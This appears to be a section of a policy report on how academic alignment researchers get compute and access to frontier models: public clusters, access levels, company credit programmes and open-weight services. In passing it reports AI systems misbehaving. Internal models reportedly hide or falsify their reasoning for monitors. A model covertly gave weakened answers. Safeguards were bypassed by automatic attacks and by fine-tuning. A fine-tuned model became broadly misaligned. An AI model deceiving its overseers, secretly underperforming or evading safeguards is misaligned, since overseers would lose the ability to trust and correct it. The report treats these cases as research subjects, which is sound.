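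Some of this concentration is expected, since these universities employ a large share of computing researchers. It would be unfair only if equally good researchers elsewhere applied less often or were rejected more often. The usage figures cannot show whether this happens, but the application process gives good reason to suspect it does. A student at a well-equipped university can test the code locally and cite earlier work at a similar scale, and is more likely to have help applying.

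The figures end before NAIRR began, and its administrators have tried to widen access with the start-up awards, office hours and training. They often mention that NAIRR has reached all 50 states, but this is a weak measure of access because it requires only one team in each state. The share of GPU-hours that went to universities outside the top category would be a better measure. The NSF also has a programme of state and regional hubs, which is meant to combine local computing with training in how to use it.

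The concentration may matter less for alignment research than for computing in general, because the field is small and many of its professors already work at large research universities. It matters more for recruiting, because a student whose professors have never used a national machine is less likely to try an experiment that requires one.

### The British approach

Much of Britain's public AI computing is in Bristol, at Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that Nvidia's *The AI Makers* describes as the country's most powerful. UK Research and Innovation, the government's main research funder, paid for the machine, which is part of Britain's AI Research Resource. According to Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, it has 5,400 GH200 chips, each combining a CPU with an H100-generation GPU.

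By comparison, the public machines on NAIRR's January 2026 list had about 1,360 GPUs of that generation, spread over five systems, and about 900 older A100s. Isambard-AI had about four times as many modern GPUs as all the listed American systems combined. Even a large American award would be limited by the size of the individual machines, the biggest of which had 608 modern GPUs, because researchers cannot easily join machines in different cities for a single training run. The British design is therefore better suited to pre-training experiments, though many separate systems work just as well for hundreds of small projects.

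This compares capacity and doesn't show how much time alignment researchers got on Isambard-AI, which they share with researchers in other fields. Even 1 percent of the machine, if used for alignment work all year, would be 54 GPUs, enough to give 13 groups the typical academic allotment of four each.

### Computing reserved for safety

Safety researchers who use a general research cloud compete with biologists, physicists and engineers for computing time. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, avoided this by setting up its own cluster and giving safety researchers free use of it. It said it did so because many researchers outside industry could not afford to work with large models and found them cumbersome to run. The cluster came with a team to help its users.

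The Center's partial list of the people it supported includes 16 professors at 14 universities, among them Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge, ETH Zurich and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. The Center also lists about 50 pieces of research, many of them well known in the field. In one, Zou and colleagues found an automatic way to get past the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. In another, Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector that asks a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie. Another, a broad test of the trustworthiness of GPT models, won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS in 2023.

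This is the clearest record of results from any of the shared computing described here. It does not prove that the cluster made the research possible, since some of the authors had other hardware and some of the experiments were cheap. Gade and colleagues, for example, needed only a few hundred dollars' worth of computing to fine-tune Llama 2 until it refused less than 1 percent of harmful instructions. The list also includes work by the Center's own staff and by other nonprofits. Still, many respected academics chose to use a cluster with fewer GPUs than some university departments had, so it probably offered something their campuses did not.

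The Center for AI Safety's compute cluster has become smaller and harder to join. It once had 256 A100 GPUs, but the Center's *CAIS Compute Cluster* lists ten machines with eight each, or 80 in total. At one point the Center accepted new outside users only if they had a safety grant from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. At another, its *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* stated that applications were closed and that the scheme was mainly for professors because capacity was limited.

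The Center also controls what people use the machines for. Its *New Project Approval Form* excludes work that improves a model's general abilities, even when this would also improve safety. Existing users must ask the staff again before starting a different project. These rules keep the GPUs for safety research, but they also let one organisation's staff decide what counts as safety. In a national programme, reviewers from many institutions share that decision.

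A much larger commitment came in October 2026, when Nvidia promised computing worth $250 million over five years for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of the $50 million a year is for the wider research community, according to the Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026). The rest will go to Imperial College London and two research efforts, BOLD (led by the University of Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London).

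Nvidia's $250 million compute donation was still only a promise in mid-October. *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that British cloud companies would supply the computing, but that Nvidia had not settled which companies or on what terms. A week later, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reported that Imperial had given no details about which projects or departments would benefit. Researchers will get machine time but no cash, so they will need other money for salaries.

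Some of the computing may also support work that only partly overlaps with alignment. BOLD develops ways for AI systems to learn and adapt alongside people, SOFAIR explores new open-source designs, and Imperial will focus on safety engineering and robotics. Nvidia says the donation is only for safety and security research. How strictly anyone enforces this restriction will depend on terms like those the Center for AI Safety wrote for its much smaller cluster.

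### Awards and pledges in GPU-hours

Providers describe their contributions in dollars, credits, machines or hours, which makes them hard to compare. GPU-hours give a common measure, although an H100 does much more work in an hour than an A100. Four GPUs running continuously supply 2,880 GPU-hours in a 30-day month and about 35,000 in a year.

Nvidia gave each NAIRR project it supported at least four DGX machines for at least a month. Each machine has eight GPUs, so the smallest award was 32 GPUs for 720 hours, or 23,040 GPU-hours. A group with four GPUs would need eight months to do the same computing. At the five-year Amazon rate from the previous section, about $1.86 per A100-hour, the award would be worth about $43,000.

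With an award of this size, a student could use 32 A100s to finish the six runs of the honesty experiment in about two weeks instead of 108 days, with more than half the award left for variations. The award would still be too small to repeat the experiment with a model of 6.9 billion parameters. It would cover only one run on A100s, leaving none for comparison, or three on H100s. These estimates are somewhat optimistic because they assume that the work divides perfectly between the machines.

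Some projects get far more computing power. A University of Michigan team that built AI models for chemistry received a cluster of 40 GPUs through NAIRR and 200,000 GPU-hours on Polaris, a Department of Energy machine. Researchers who need even more can compete for time on the department's biggest supercomputers through INCITE, a separate programme that the department's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* recommended to applicants.

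The table compares these amounts. Nvidia's pledge is given as a range because its size in GPU-hours depends on how the company prices an hour, assumed here to be $2 to $5.

| Source of computing | GPU-hours | Time needed on four GPUs | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah project on the Lonestar system | 5,000, if counted per GPU | 52 days | Award |
| Smallest Nvidia award through NAIRR | 23,040 | 8 months | Award |
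| Michigan chemistry project on Polaris | 200,000 | 6 years | Award |
| Center for AI Safety cluster, one year | 700,000 | 20 years | Capacity |
| Voltage Park's contribution to NAIRR | 1 million | 29 years | Pledge |
| Nvidia's British pledge, one year | 10 to 25 million | 285 to 715 years | Pledge |
| Isambard-AI, one year | 47 million | 1,350 years | Capacity |

If Nvidia delivers in full, its British pledge would run 1,100 to 2,900 GPUs all year, which is 14 to 36 times the size of the Center for AI Safety's cluster. It would be the first computing reserved for safety that is large enough for many academic groups to run pre-training experiments at once. However, a company can fulfil the same pledge with less than half the hardware if it values its donation at the highest price it charges.

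The large totals are also divided among many users. NAIRR has supported about 340 research projects a year since its first awards. If a year's projects shared the listed A100s and newer GPUs evenly over 12 months, with no other users, each would have six or seven GPUs. Other programmes use the same machines, which lowers the average, while donated clouds and older chips raise it. On this rough estimate, a typical NAIRR project gets more than a typical academic group has on campus, but not ten times more. For comparison, the 100,000-GPU cluster that xAI had in 2024 could supply Nvidia's minimum award in 14 minutes.

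### What shared hardware cannot fix

Every scheme described here gives out computing for a limited time. A NAIRR project ends after 12 months, and the researcher must reapply to continue. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) also found that none of the company programmes it reviewed offered long-term access that renews automatically. Lavinda found that six of ten programmes did not state how long access would last. The schemes can also end. The NSF award that supports ACCESS runs out in 2027.

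Expiry dates on compute awards harm some kinds of alignment research more than others. A student who needs one large training run for a paper may lose nothing when the award ends. But a group that tests each new open-weight model for deception needs the same machines every few months, and it cannot promise to keep testing if each round depends on a new application. A professor also cannot safely offer a doctoral student a four-year project that depends on four separate awards.

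Research groups also need skilled people to use shared hardware. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) notes that training a model in parallel across a national cluster is difficult, and that academic software often stops working when its developers leave or maintenance funding runs out. Each national machine has its own queue, storage and software, so groups that switch machines have to adapt their code. The new NAIRR centre can provide documentation and answer questions, but it is unlikely to give every project an engineer who stays with it for months, as a colleague at a frontier lab could.

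A cluster can run only the models whose weights its users have. NAIRR's credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models provide only API access. A student with a million GPU-hours could train any open-weight model that fits on the machine, or study its internals, but could not study the internals of Claude or GPT.

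## What can be studied through an API and what needs deeper access

What outsiders can learn about a closed model such as Claude or GPT depends on the outputs and controls the company offers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes several levels of access. With black-box access, a researcher sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, and white-box access lets the researcher observe and change everything inside it. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company built and tested the model, such as its training data, code and internal test results.

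Researchers define these levels of access differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access or something very close to it. An example from Casper and colleagues makes the practical differences easier to see. They discuss sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users, and imagine a model that answers differently depending on whether the user claims to be conservative or liberal.

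### The public API

With an ordinary API account, a researcher can ask a model the same factual questions many times, changing only the user's stated politics, and count how often the answers change. This shows whether the model panders in those situations, but not in others. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so black-box tests can prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out. The results also depend on which inputs the researcher thinks to try, and a company that knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the cause. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because its explanation often differs from how it produced the answer.

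Black-box tests have one advantage over deeper methods, which is that, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues, their results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. A customer could receive any answer that a researcher gets through the public API, whereas a pattern in a model's internals may never affect anyone. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers. They found that basic access was enough for many tests of capability and safety, though their interviewees thought the field would eventually have to look beyond behaviour.

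### Extra outputs and fewer filters

Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and a company can choose to show researchers these probabilities. They make rare behaviour much cheaper to measure. Suppose a model gives a pandering one-word answer once in 10,000 tries. A researcher who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. A test with 1,000 such questions would take 30 million queries. At 100 tokens each, the input alone would cost about $24,000 at the $8 per million tokens given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). With the probabilities, the researcher could estimate the rate from 1,000 queries. The saving is smaller if the model reasons at length before it answers, because the probability of the final word then depends on that reasoning.

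A company can also let researchers switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs, read the model's unedited reasoning, or use a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues still class these as black-box access, since the researcher sees only text. These options help researchers find out whether the model itself behaves well or a filter is catching its mistakes, and whether a low score on a dangerous task reflects inability or refusal. However, researchers cannot tell from the unedited reasoning whether the written steps determined the answer.

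### Fine-tuning

With fine-tuning access, a researcher can train a private copy of the model while the weights stay on the company's servers. The researcher can then test how thoroughly the company's own training removed a behaviour. If a few dozen examples bring sycophancy back, the earlier training may only have suppressed it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples undid a language model's safety training almost entirely.

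This result is hard to interpret without a comparison, because the examples might have taught the model to pander from scratch. To rule this out, the researcher would want to give the same examples to a version of the model that had never shown the behaviour, and only the company can supply that version.

The company also decides what kind of training its service allows. A researcher might want to penalise any difference between the answers given to conservative and liberal users. This requires customising the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. Charnock and colleagues class that as white-box access. Bucknall and Trager asked companies to disclose more about how their fine-tuning works. Without those details, a researcher can't tell whether a strange result comes from the model or the service. Even with them, the researcher can't see what fine-tuning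 changed inside the network.

### White-box access

White-box access exposes the model's activations, the internal numbers that researchers use for probing and steering. For the sycophancy example, Casper and colleagues suggest training a detector to predict the user's politics from these activations. The detector's failure would be stronger evidence against political pandering than many good answers, because a model cannot adapt its answers to information it does not represent internally.

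The detector could also fail because it is too simple to find the information, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect. Even if it finds the information, the model may not use it. The researcher can check whether it does by altering the relevant activations. Bucknall and Trager therefore list the ability to modify a model's internals separately from the ability to inspect them.

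White-box access also provides gradients, which show how a small change to any internal number would affect a chosen result. Researchers use them to search for failures systematically instead of guessing at inputs. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on closed models by working on an open model, then found that the attacks also worked on the closed one. Outsiders can therefore get some of the benefits of white-box access indirectly, but the closed model may have weaknesses that the open one lacks.

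Studying the finished network does not reveal which part of the training made it sycophantic.

### Training data and earlier versions

To find out where a behaviour came from, researchers need the training data and copies of the model saved during training. If sycophancy first appears after the stage in which people rate the model's answers, the raters may have been rewarding agreement. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, an early proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggested letting outsiders study how a model's behaviour develops through training. A company could do this without exposing the model's internals by letting researchers query saved copies through an API. Training data would also help researchers check whether the model had already seen their test questions.

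Even with all this material, researchers would have only a strong suspicion about the cause. To confirm it, someone would have to repeat the training with different ratings, and only the company can do that at full scale.

Companies appear to have shared very little of this kind of information. Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any frontier company had given outside evaluators more than general information about its training data, such as which topics it had excluded. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees often could not form hypotheses or draw conclusions because they knew too little about how a model was built. Lack of access had ended some research agendas, including work on behaviour that only the most capable models show. These interviews date from 2023, and stronger open-weight models may since have made some of those projects possible.

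### Models that change during a study

Replicating an experiment on a closed model requires the same weights, filters and settings that the original team used. Lab employees can keep copies of all three, but outside researchers can use only what the company still offers. Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies keep old versions available to researchers after releasing new ones, and Charnock and colleagues made the same recommendation in 2026.

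Anthropic's strongest models changed several times that year:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launch | Fable: the public; Mythos: selected partners |
| 11 June | Anthropic revises its account of Fable's limits on AI development work | No change |
| Mid-June | The US government restricts Fable | Not available to the public |
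| 1 July | Fable is back with a new filter | The public |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launch | Fable: the public; Mythos: approved organisations |

The US government restricted Fable after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around its safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter blocked that technique in over 99 percent of cases. A researcher who tested how Fable handled security questions on 10 June and again in July could have got different results even if the model's weights had not changed.

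The June change was a more serious problem for research because the original limits were hidden. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Alignment researchers who study whether models secretly underperform on this kind of task could have mistaken the company's intervention for the model's own behaviour.

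Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of all traffic, but AI researchers were much more likely than other customers to trigger them. After a day of criticism, the company apologised and said it would make the limits visible, though it warned of more false alarms.

Visible limits can also distort a study if researchers don't record them. Fable passes requests on several sensitive subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Anthropic estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this would happen in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. In an automated experiment with thousands of questions, a researcher who misses the notices would mix two models' answers in one set of results.

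### Terms and filters that block safety tests

Terms of use can rule out some experiments. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes a clause in Anthropic's consumer terms that bars users from developing competing products and extends to using Claude "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". On a narrow reading, the clause only stops a rival from building a chatbot, but a literal reading could also cover a student who uses Claude to train a small model for an alignment experiment. Researchers asked each other whether their work would trigger Fable's hidden limits but could not work it out, and many hesitated to use the model at all.

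Automated filters can block permitted work too. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, predicted that safeguards would not greatly disadvantage outside safety researchers, because its author had not seen any of them complain. Several then complained in the replies. One reported that cybersecurity filters had become "a huge issue" for research on AI control, which studies how to limit the damage a model could do if it acted against its users. Another, who did strategy research, reported often being blocked when asking Fable to review documents. A third wrote that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did not have a version of Fable without the filters on AI development.

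These individual accounts can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that the filters don't reliably distinguish safety research from the activities it studies. This is unsurprising, since a test of whether a model would help with a cyberattack has to include a request for that help. Legal protection for researchers could address the terms of use, but it wouldn't stop filters from blocking their requests.

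### Models that outsiders cannot use

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it published a 244-page description but did not release the model to the public, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Anthropic gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the programme grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries.

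Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 were also restricted. Each is the same underlying model as the Fable model with the same number, but has fewer safeguards. By November, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. OpenAI has a similar scheme for cybersecurity work. A professor who studies deception in AI systems fits neither category, and one reply to *Model access for third-parties* noted that there seemed to be no equivalent scheme for lifting the filters on AI development.

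The delay before the public gets a comparable model is easiest to measure for Mythos. Fable 5 came out nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, but Anthropic had Mythos in house by late February, so the full delay was about three and a half months. *Model access for third-parties* guesses that public models will probably lag three to six months behind the best internal ones.

Epoch AI measured the difference in capability rather than in time to release. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cybersecurity tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Cybersecurity was the reason for restricting Mythos, so the model's lead in other areas may have been smaller.

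The gap may have grown since then. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, though Mills does not say how many months ahead they are. They also said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Alignment researchers want to study this behaviour, but those at universities cannot examine the models in which it reportedly occurs. Staff at both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would turn a delay in access into a permanent gap.

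Unreleased models also speed up the work of the people who have them. In the essay's speculative forecast, the best internal model makes software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028, while a model three months older makes it about twice as fast. By February 2029 the figures are 84 times and 9 times, so a constant delay would matter more if progress accelerated. The author expects these numbers to overstate the gap for safety researchers, who do less software work.

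### Why companies restrict access

Companies restrict access partly to prevent misuse. When Anthropic launched Fable, it warned that without safeguards, people could use the model's cybersecurity abilities to cause serious damage. Charnock and colleagues agree that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to assist an attack. This risk is a good reason to control who gets unfiltered models or fine-tuning, which can remove a model's refusals, but a much weaker reason to withhold token probabilities from someone who can already read the model's answers.

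Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and information about training data could help a competitor copy the company's methods. Casper and colleagues reply that financial auditors handle similar secrets under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. They add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

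Theft of the weights would do the most lasting harm, because a thief could run the model without any filters and the company could not take it back. Researchers have proposed two main ways to allow deeper study without handing over the weights:

- **Work on site.** Researchers use the model in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities.
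- **A research API.** Researchers send their analysis to the company's servers and receive only the results. In one version, they first develop the analysis on a mock model that they can inspect freely, and the company then runs it on the real one.

On-site work gives researchers more freedom but suits a short inspection better than a doctoral project, which may need dozens of rounds of experiments over several months. A research API suits a long project better but is harder to secure. Casper and colleagues note that some combinations of weights and activations might let a researcher reconstruct parts of the model, while a small sample of the weights would probably be harmless. Someone therefore has to judge which requests are safe, because a ban on downloading weights is not enough. Casper and colleagues call designing such an API an open research problem.

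Anthropic placed hidden limits on Fable for a different reason. It did not want to help other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards, a concern that no arrangement for securing the weights would address. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research, so the policy would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Anthropic's concern may be sincere, but the policy also protected its commercial position.

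Outside access also takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard procedures and a dedicated contact at each company. They consider grey-box access "clearly within reach" with existing safeguards. *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends first that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. One reply to *Model access for third-parties* argued that deeper access will become cheaper anyway, because companies need systems that stay secure even if an employee is a spy.

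In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as far as public information showed, outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access, the deepest form of access in these proposals, on closed models. The proposals also focus on auditors, whose needs differ from those of academics. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers 20 business days appropriate for most outside evaluations, and some evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. Neither is long enough for a doctoral project that needs many rounds of experiments. Doctoral students also have to publish, whereas auditors can report confidentially to the company, so a confidentiality agreement that protects the company's secrets could make the access useless for a thesis.

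## What access programmes and open-weight models give outside researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic give outside researchers free API credits, usually up to $1,000 at a time, and in 2026 both began offering academics free or cheap subscriptions. Recipients get much the same black-box access as paying customers. Researchers who need to see or change a model's internals generally have to use an open-weight model.

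### Free credits for safety research

Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program focuses on safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, staff review applications on the first Monday of each month and normally award $1,000. They sometimes receive thousands of applications in a week, and they do not reply to unsuccessful applicants or explain their decisions.

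OpenAI's Researcher Access Program also covers subjects such as fairness and AI's effects on society. Applicants must belong to a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* sets the maximum award at $1,000. Recipients must spend it within 12 months and cannot transfer it to a new university. OpenAI reviews applications every three months, and successful applicants wait another four to six weeks for their credits. A student who applies just after a review could wait about four months, roughly the median length of a foundation-model project.

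In a simple test, an award of $1,000 would pay for 1.25 million questions of 100 tokens each to Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens, though the answers cost extra. The same award would cover only one twenty-fourth of the input for the search for rare behaviour described in the previous section. Tests of agents also use up credits much faster than simple tests, because an agent may read and write many thousands of tokens in a single task.

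Neither programme includes unreleased models. In its call for applications, *Researcher Access Program*, OpenAI lists interpretability as an area of interest and asks how models work "mechanistically". But the credits pay only for API access to public models, so applicants could study that question only indirectly unless they also used an open-weight model.

Both companies also hold recipients to their ordinary usage policies. This is a problem for researchers who do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, because their work can look like abuse. OpenAI tells researchers who think it has suspended them by mistake to appeal. Anthropic points researchers to its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find ways past its safeguards. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can also ask that person to request an exemption, which favours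 professors with friends or former students at the company.

Neither company's description of its programme lists the papers it has supported, and Lavinda, whose ten programmes included six from these two companies, found that most reported no results. Acknowledgements in papers give some idea:

- *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) credits OpenAI with providing the GPT-4o credits that made its experiments possible.
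- *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) thanks OpenAI for research access to several models, and DeepSeek and Meta for the weights of theirs.
- *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) acknowledges OpenAI research credits along with money from Microsoft and two foundations.
- *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) had an award from Google's Gemini Academic Program, and a colleague contributed Anthropic credits.

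Company credits evidently help researchers publish, including on alignment. But all four projects also had other support, and only the first acknowledgement says that one company's credits made the experiments possible. Acknowledgements also don't show how many good applicants gave up after a rejection.

### Subscriptions for academics

In July 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which is meant to reach 100,000 people through 2027, with the first 10,000 due to get access that summer. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits the offer to selected degree-granting institutions with a high level of research activity, so an AI professor at a small teaching college would probably not qualify. Each successful applicant can invite four collaborators. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* reports that participants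 get a year of access roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month account. That is worth about $2,400 per person, more than twice the maximum credit award for someone studying the safety of OpenAI's models.

Anthropic followed on 27 August with 10,000 seats on a Claude plan for scientists. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, which allow five times as much use, cost $15 a month. The head of a research group at a university or nonprofit institute applies and can then add seats, up to a total of 25. Computer scientists are eligible, and most applicants hear back within seven business days.

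The Claude plan includes API credits, which makes it useful for alignment experiments. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* lists monthly credits of $20 for a standard seat and $100 for a premium seat, up to $500 for the whole group. A professor and four students with premium seats would pay $900 over a year and receive up to $6,000 in credits, six times the usual award from Anthropic's programme for alignment researchers. With standard seats, which are free, they would receive $1,200 in credits.

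Anthropic's AI for Science programme offers larger awards, of up to $50,000 in credits per project, and any researcher may apply. *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (Anthropic, 2026) reports support for hundreds of projects in biology, medicine, physics, chemistry, climate science and mathematics, but safety research is not among the fields listed. Under the programme's rules, Anthropic chooses recipients at its sole discretion and may cancel the programme at any time.

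| Programme | Who can apply | What it gives | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic External Researcher Access | Safety and alignment researchers | Usually $1,000 in API credits | Not specified |
| OpenAI Researcher Access | Researchers at universities, research organisations and nonprofits | Up to $1,000 in API credits | 12 months |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Researchers at selected research universities | A subscription worth about $200 a month | 12 months |
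| Claude Team plan for scientists | Heads of academic and nonprofit research groups | Up to 25 free or $15 seats, with API credits | 12 months |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Any researcher with a scientific project | Up to $50,000 in credits | Not specified |

In all five programmes, the company chooses who gets in and provides black-box access. Axios pointed out that OpenAI's subscription offer is aimed at the sciences in general and does not include access to the weights and training data, a central request from people who study AI itself.

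The objection is right about interpretability and research into where a model's behaviour comes from, because a subscription helps with neither. It is also poorly suited to sending a model thousands of automated questions, which researchers normally do through the API. But alignment researchers also write code, read papers and prove theorems, and for a theorist the subscription may be the most useful thing a company could offer. OpenAI gives the example of Barna Saha, Yinzhan Xu and Christopher Ye, who used GPT-5.5 Pro to develop a proof about how efficiently computers can solve certain geometry problems.

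### Deeper access by arrangement

A few outsiders get much more access than this. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found that Anthropic and OpenAI reserve deeper access for selected testing partners. Meta let outside evaluators try several versions of its Muse Spark model before release. The institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) noted that Anthropic had given employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Many academics want this kind of access, but it went to one person, and Anthropic advertises no way for others to apply for it.

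Google DeepMind may have something closer to a public scheme. The 2026 index lists a safety research fund of $5 million to $15 million a year that is open to academics and lets recipients use the company's models and research infrastructure under an agreement. The terms are uncertain because the index relies on a third-party list of grants.

Anthropic has also tried sharing data about how people use Claude. In spring 2026, it let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw the resulting categories and percentages but never the conversations themselves. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

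The agreements let all three groups publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review a study only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. Those are good terms, although Anthropic (2026) found the pilot slow and expensive to run. Repeated privacy reviews made it impractical for outsiders to refine their questions over several weeks, as employees do, so they practised on a public set of conversations instead. Some questions that worked well on those conversations gave misleading results on Claude's data. On the scale of access levels, the pilot provided information from outside the model, which helps people studying how AI is used more than those studying why a model behaves as it does.

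Fine-tuning access is shrinking. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute counted OpenAI's public fine-tuning service as deep access for researchers. OpenAI announced restrictions on the service in May 2026. According to the company's notice, which a customer posted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and after that nobody can. Models already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning through its own API, and its research credits do not cover the preview it offers through Amazon's cloud.

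This loss matters because a well-known alignment result came from OpenAI's service. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used it to train GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. From January 2027, an outsider will not be able to run the same experiment on a new OpenAI model unless the company makes an exception or releases the weights.

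### Open-weight models and shared services

Researchers can use an open-weight model without applying for access, and the developer cannot change a downloaded copy halfway through a study. The developer may still keep the training data private. According to the 2026 index, DeepSeek also releases copies saved during training, which help researchers study how a behaviour develops.

The companies that supply this access do little else for outside safety researchers. The Future of Life Institute found no grants or mentoring from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, and its reviewers gave each an overall safety grade of D- or F. Yet a student can examine the internals of DeepSeek's large models but not those of models from Anthropic, which received the highest grade.

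Researchers whose machines are too small for the largest open models can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University developed with the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, NCSA, and a $9 million award from the NSF. NDIF keeps open models loaded on shared GPUs and lets researchers experiment on them remotely. An experiment works like this:

1. The researcher writes a short program with NNsight, a free extension of PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. The program might record the activations in layer 40, or change them and record how the answer differs.
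2. NNsight turns the program into a list of operations to carry out at particular points in the model's computation. *NNsight and NDIF* calls this an intervention graph.
3. NDIF carries out those operations while the model runs on its machines.
4. The researcher receives the results without ever downloading the model.

A single experiment may take a fraction of a second, so many people can share one loaded copy of a model. Twenty students with their own copies of Llama 3.1 70B would tie up at least 40 A100s, which would be idle most of the time while the students thought about what to try next. NDIF's *The Fabric* suggests developing a method on a small model on your own computer and then running the same code on a large one.

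NDIF's hardware is modest. In 2026 it had one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four older A40s each, according to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*. It kept two versions of Llama 3.1 ready for immediate use. It could also load the 405-billion-parameter version or the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, but not both at once, because the eight H200s have only about 1,130 GB of memory in total. All four models date from 2024 or January 2025, so users of the standard selection were studying systems well behind the frontier, although NDIF can load other models on request.

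The service is free to researchers and students with an American affiliation or collaborator. Others can run NNsight on their own hardware. NDIF also trains users through a network of 63 universities and colleges, and its online discussion group has more than 1,200 members.

NDIF lists 32 papers as research using its service, and claims more than 110 on its home page for NDIF and NNsight together. The larger number presumably includes many papers that used the software on researchers' own machines. Even 32 is a good result for a few dozen GPUs, but NDIF is built for running models, so a student who wants to retrain a large one still needs a cluster.

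Researchers who only need a model's answers have other options, such as the shared service at Argonne National Laboratory. It offers open models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and authorised researchers can log in with their university accounts, according to Lab Manager's *Argonne National Laboratory Launches Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science*.

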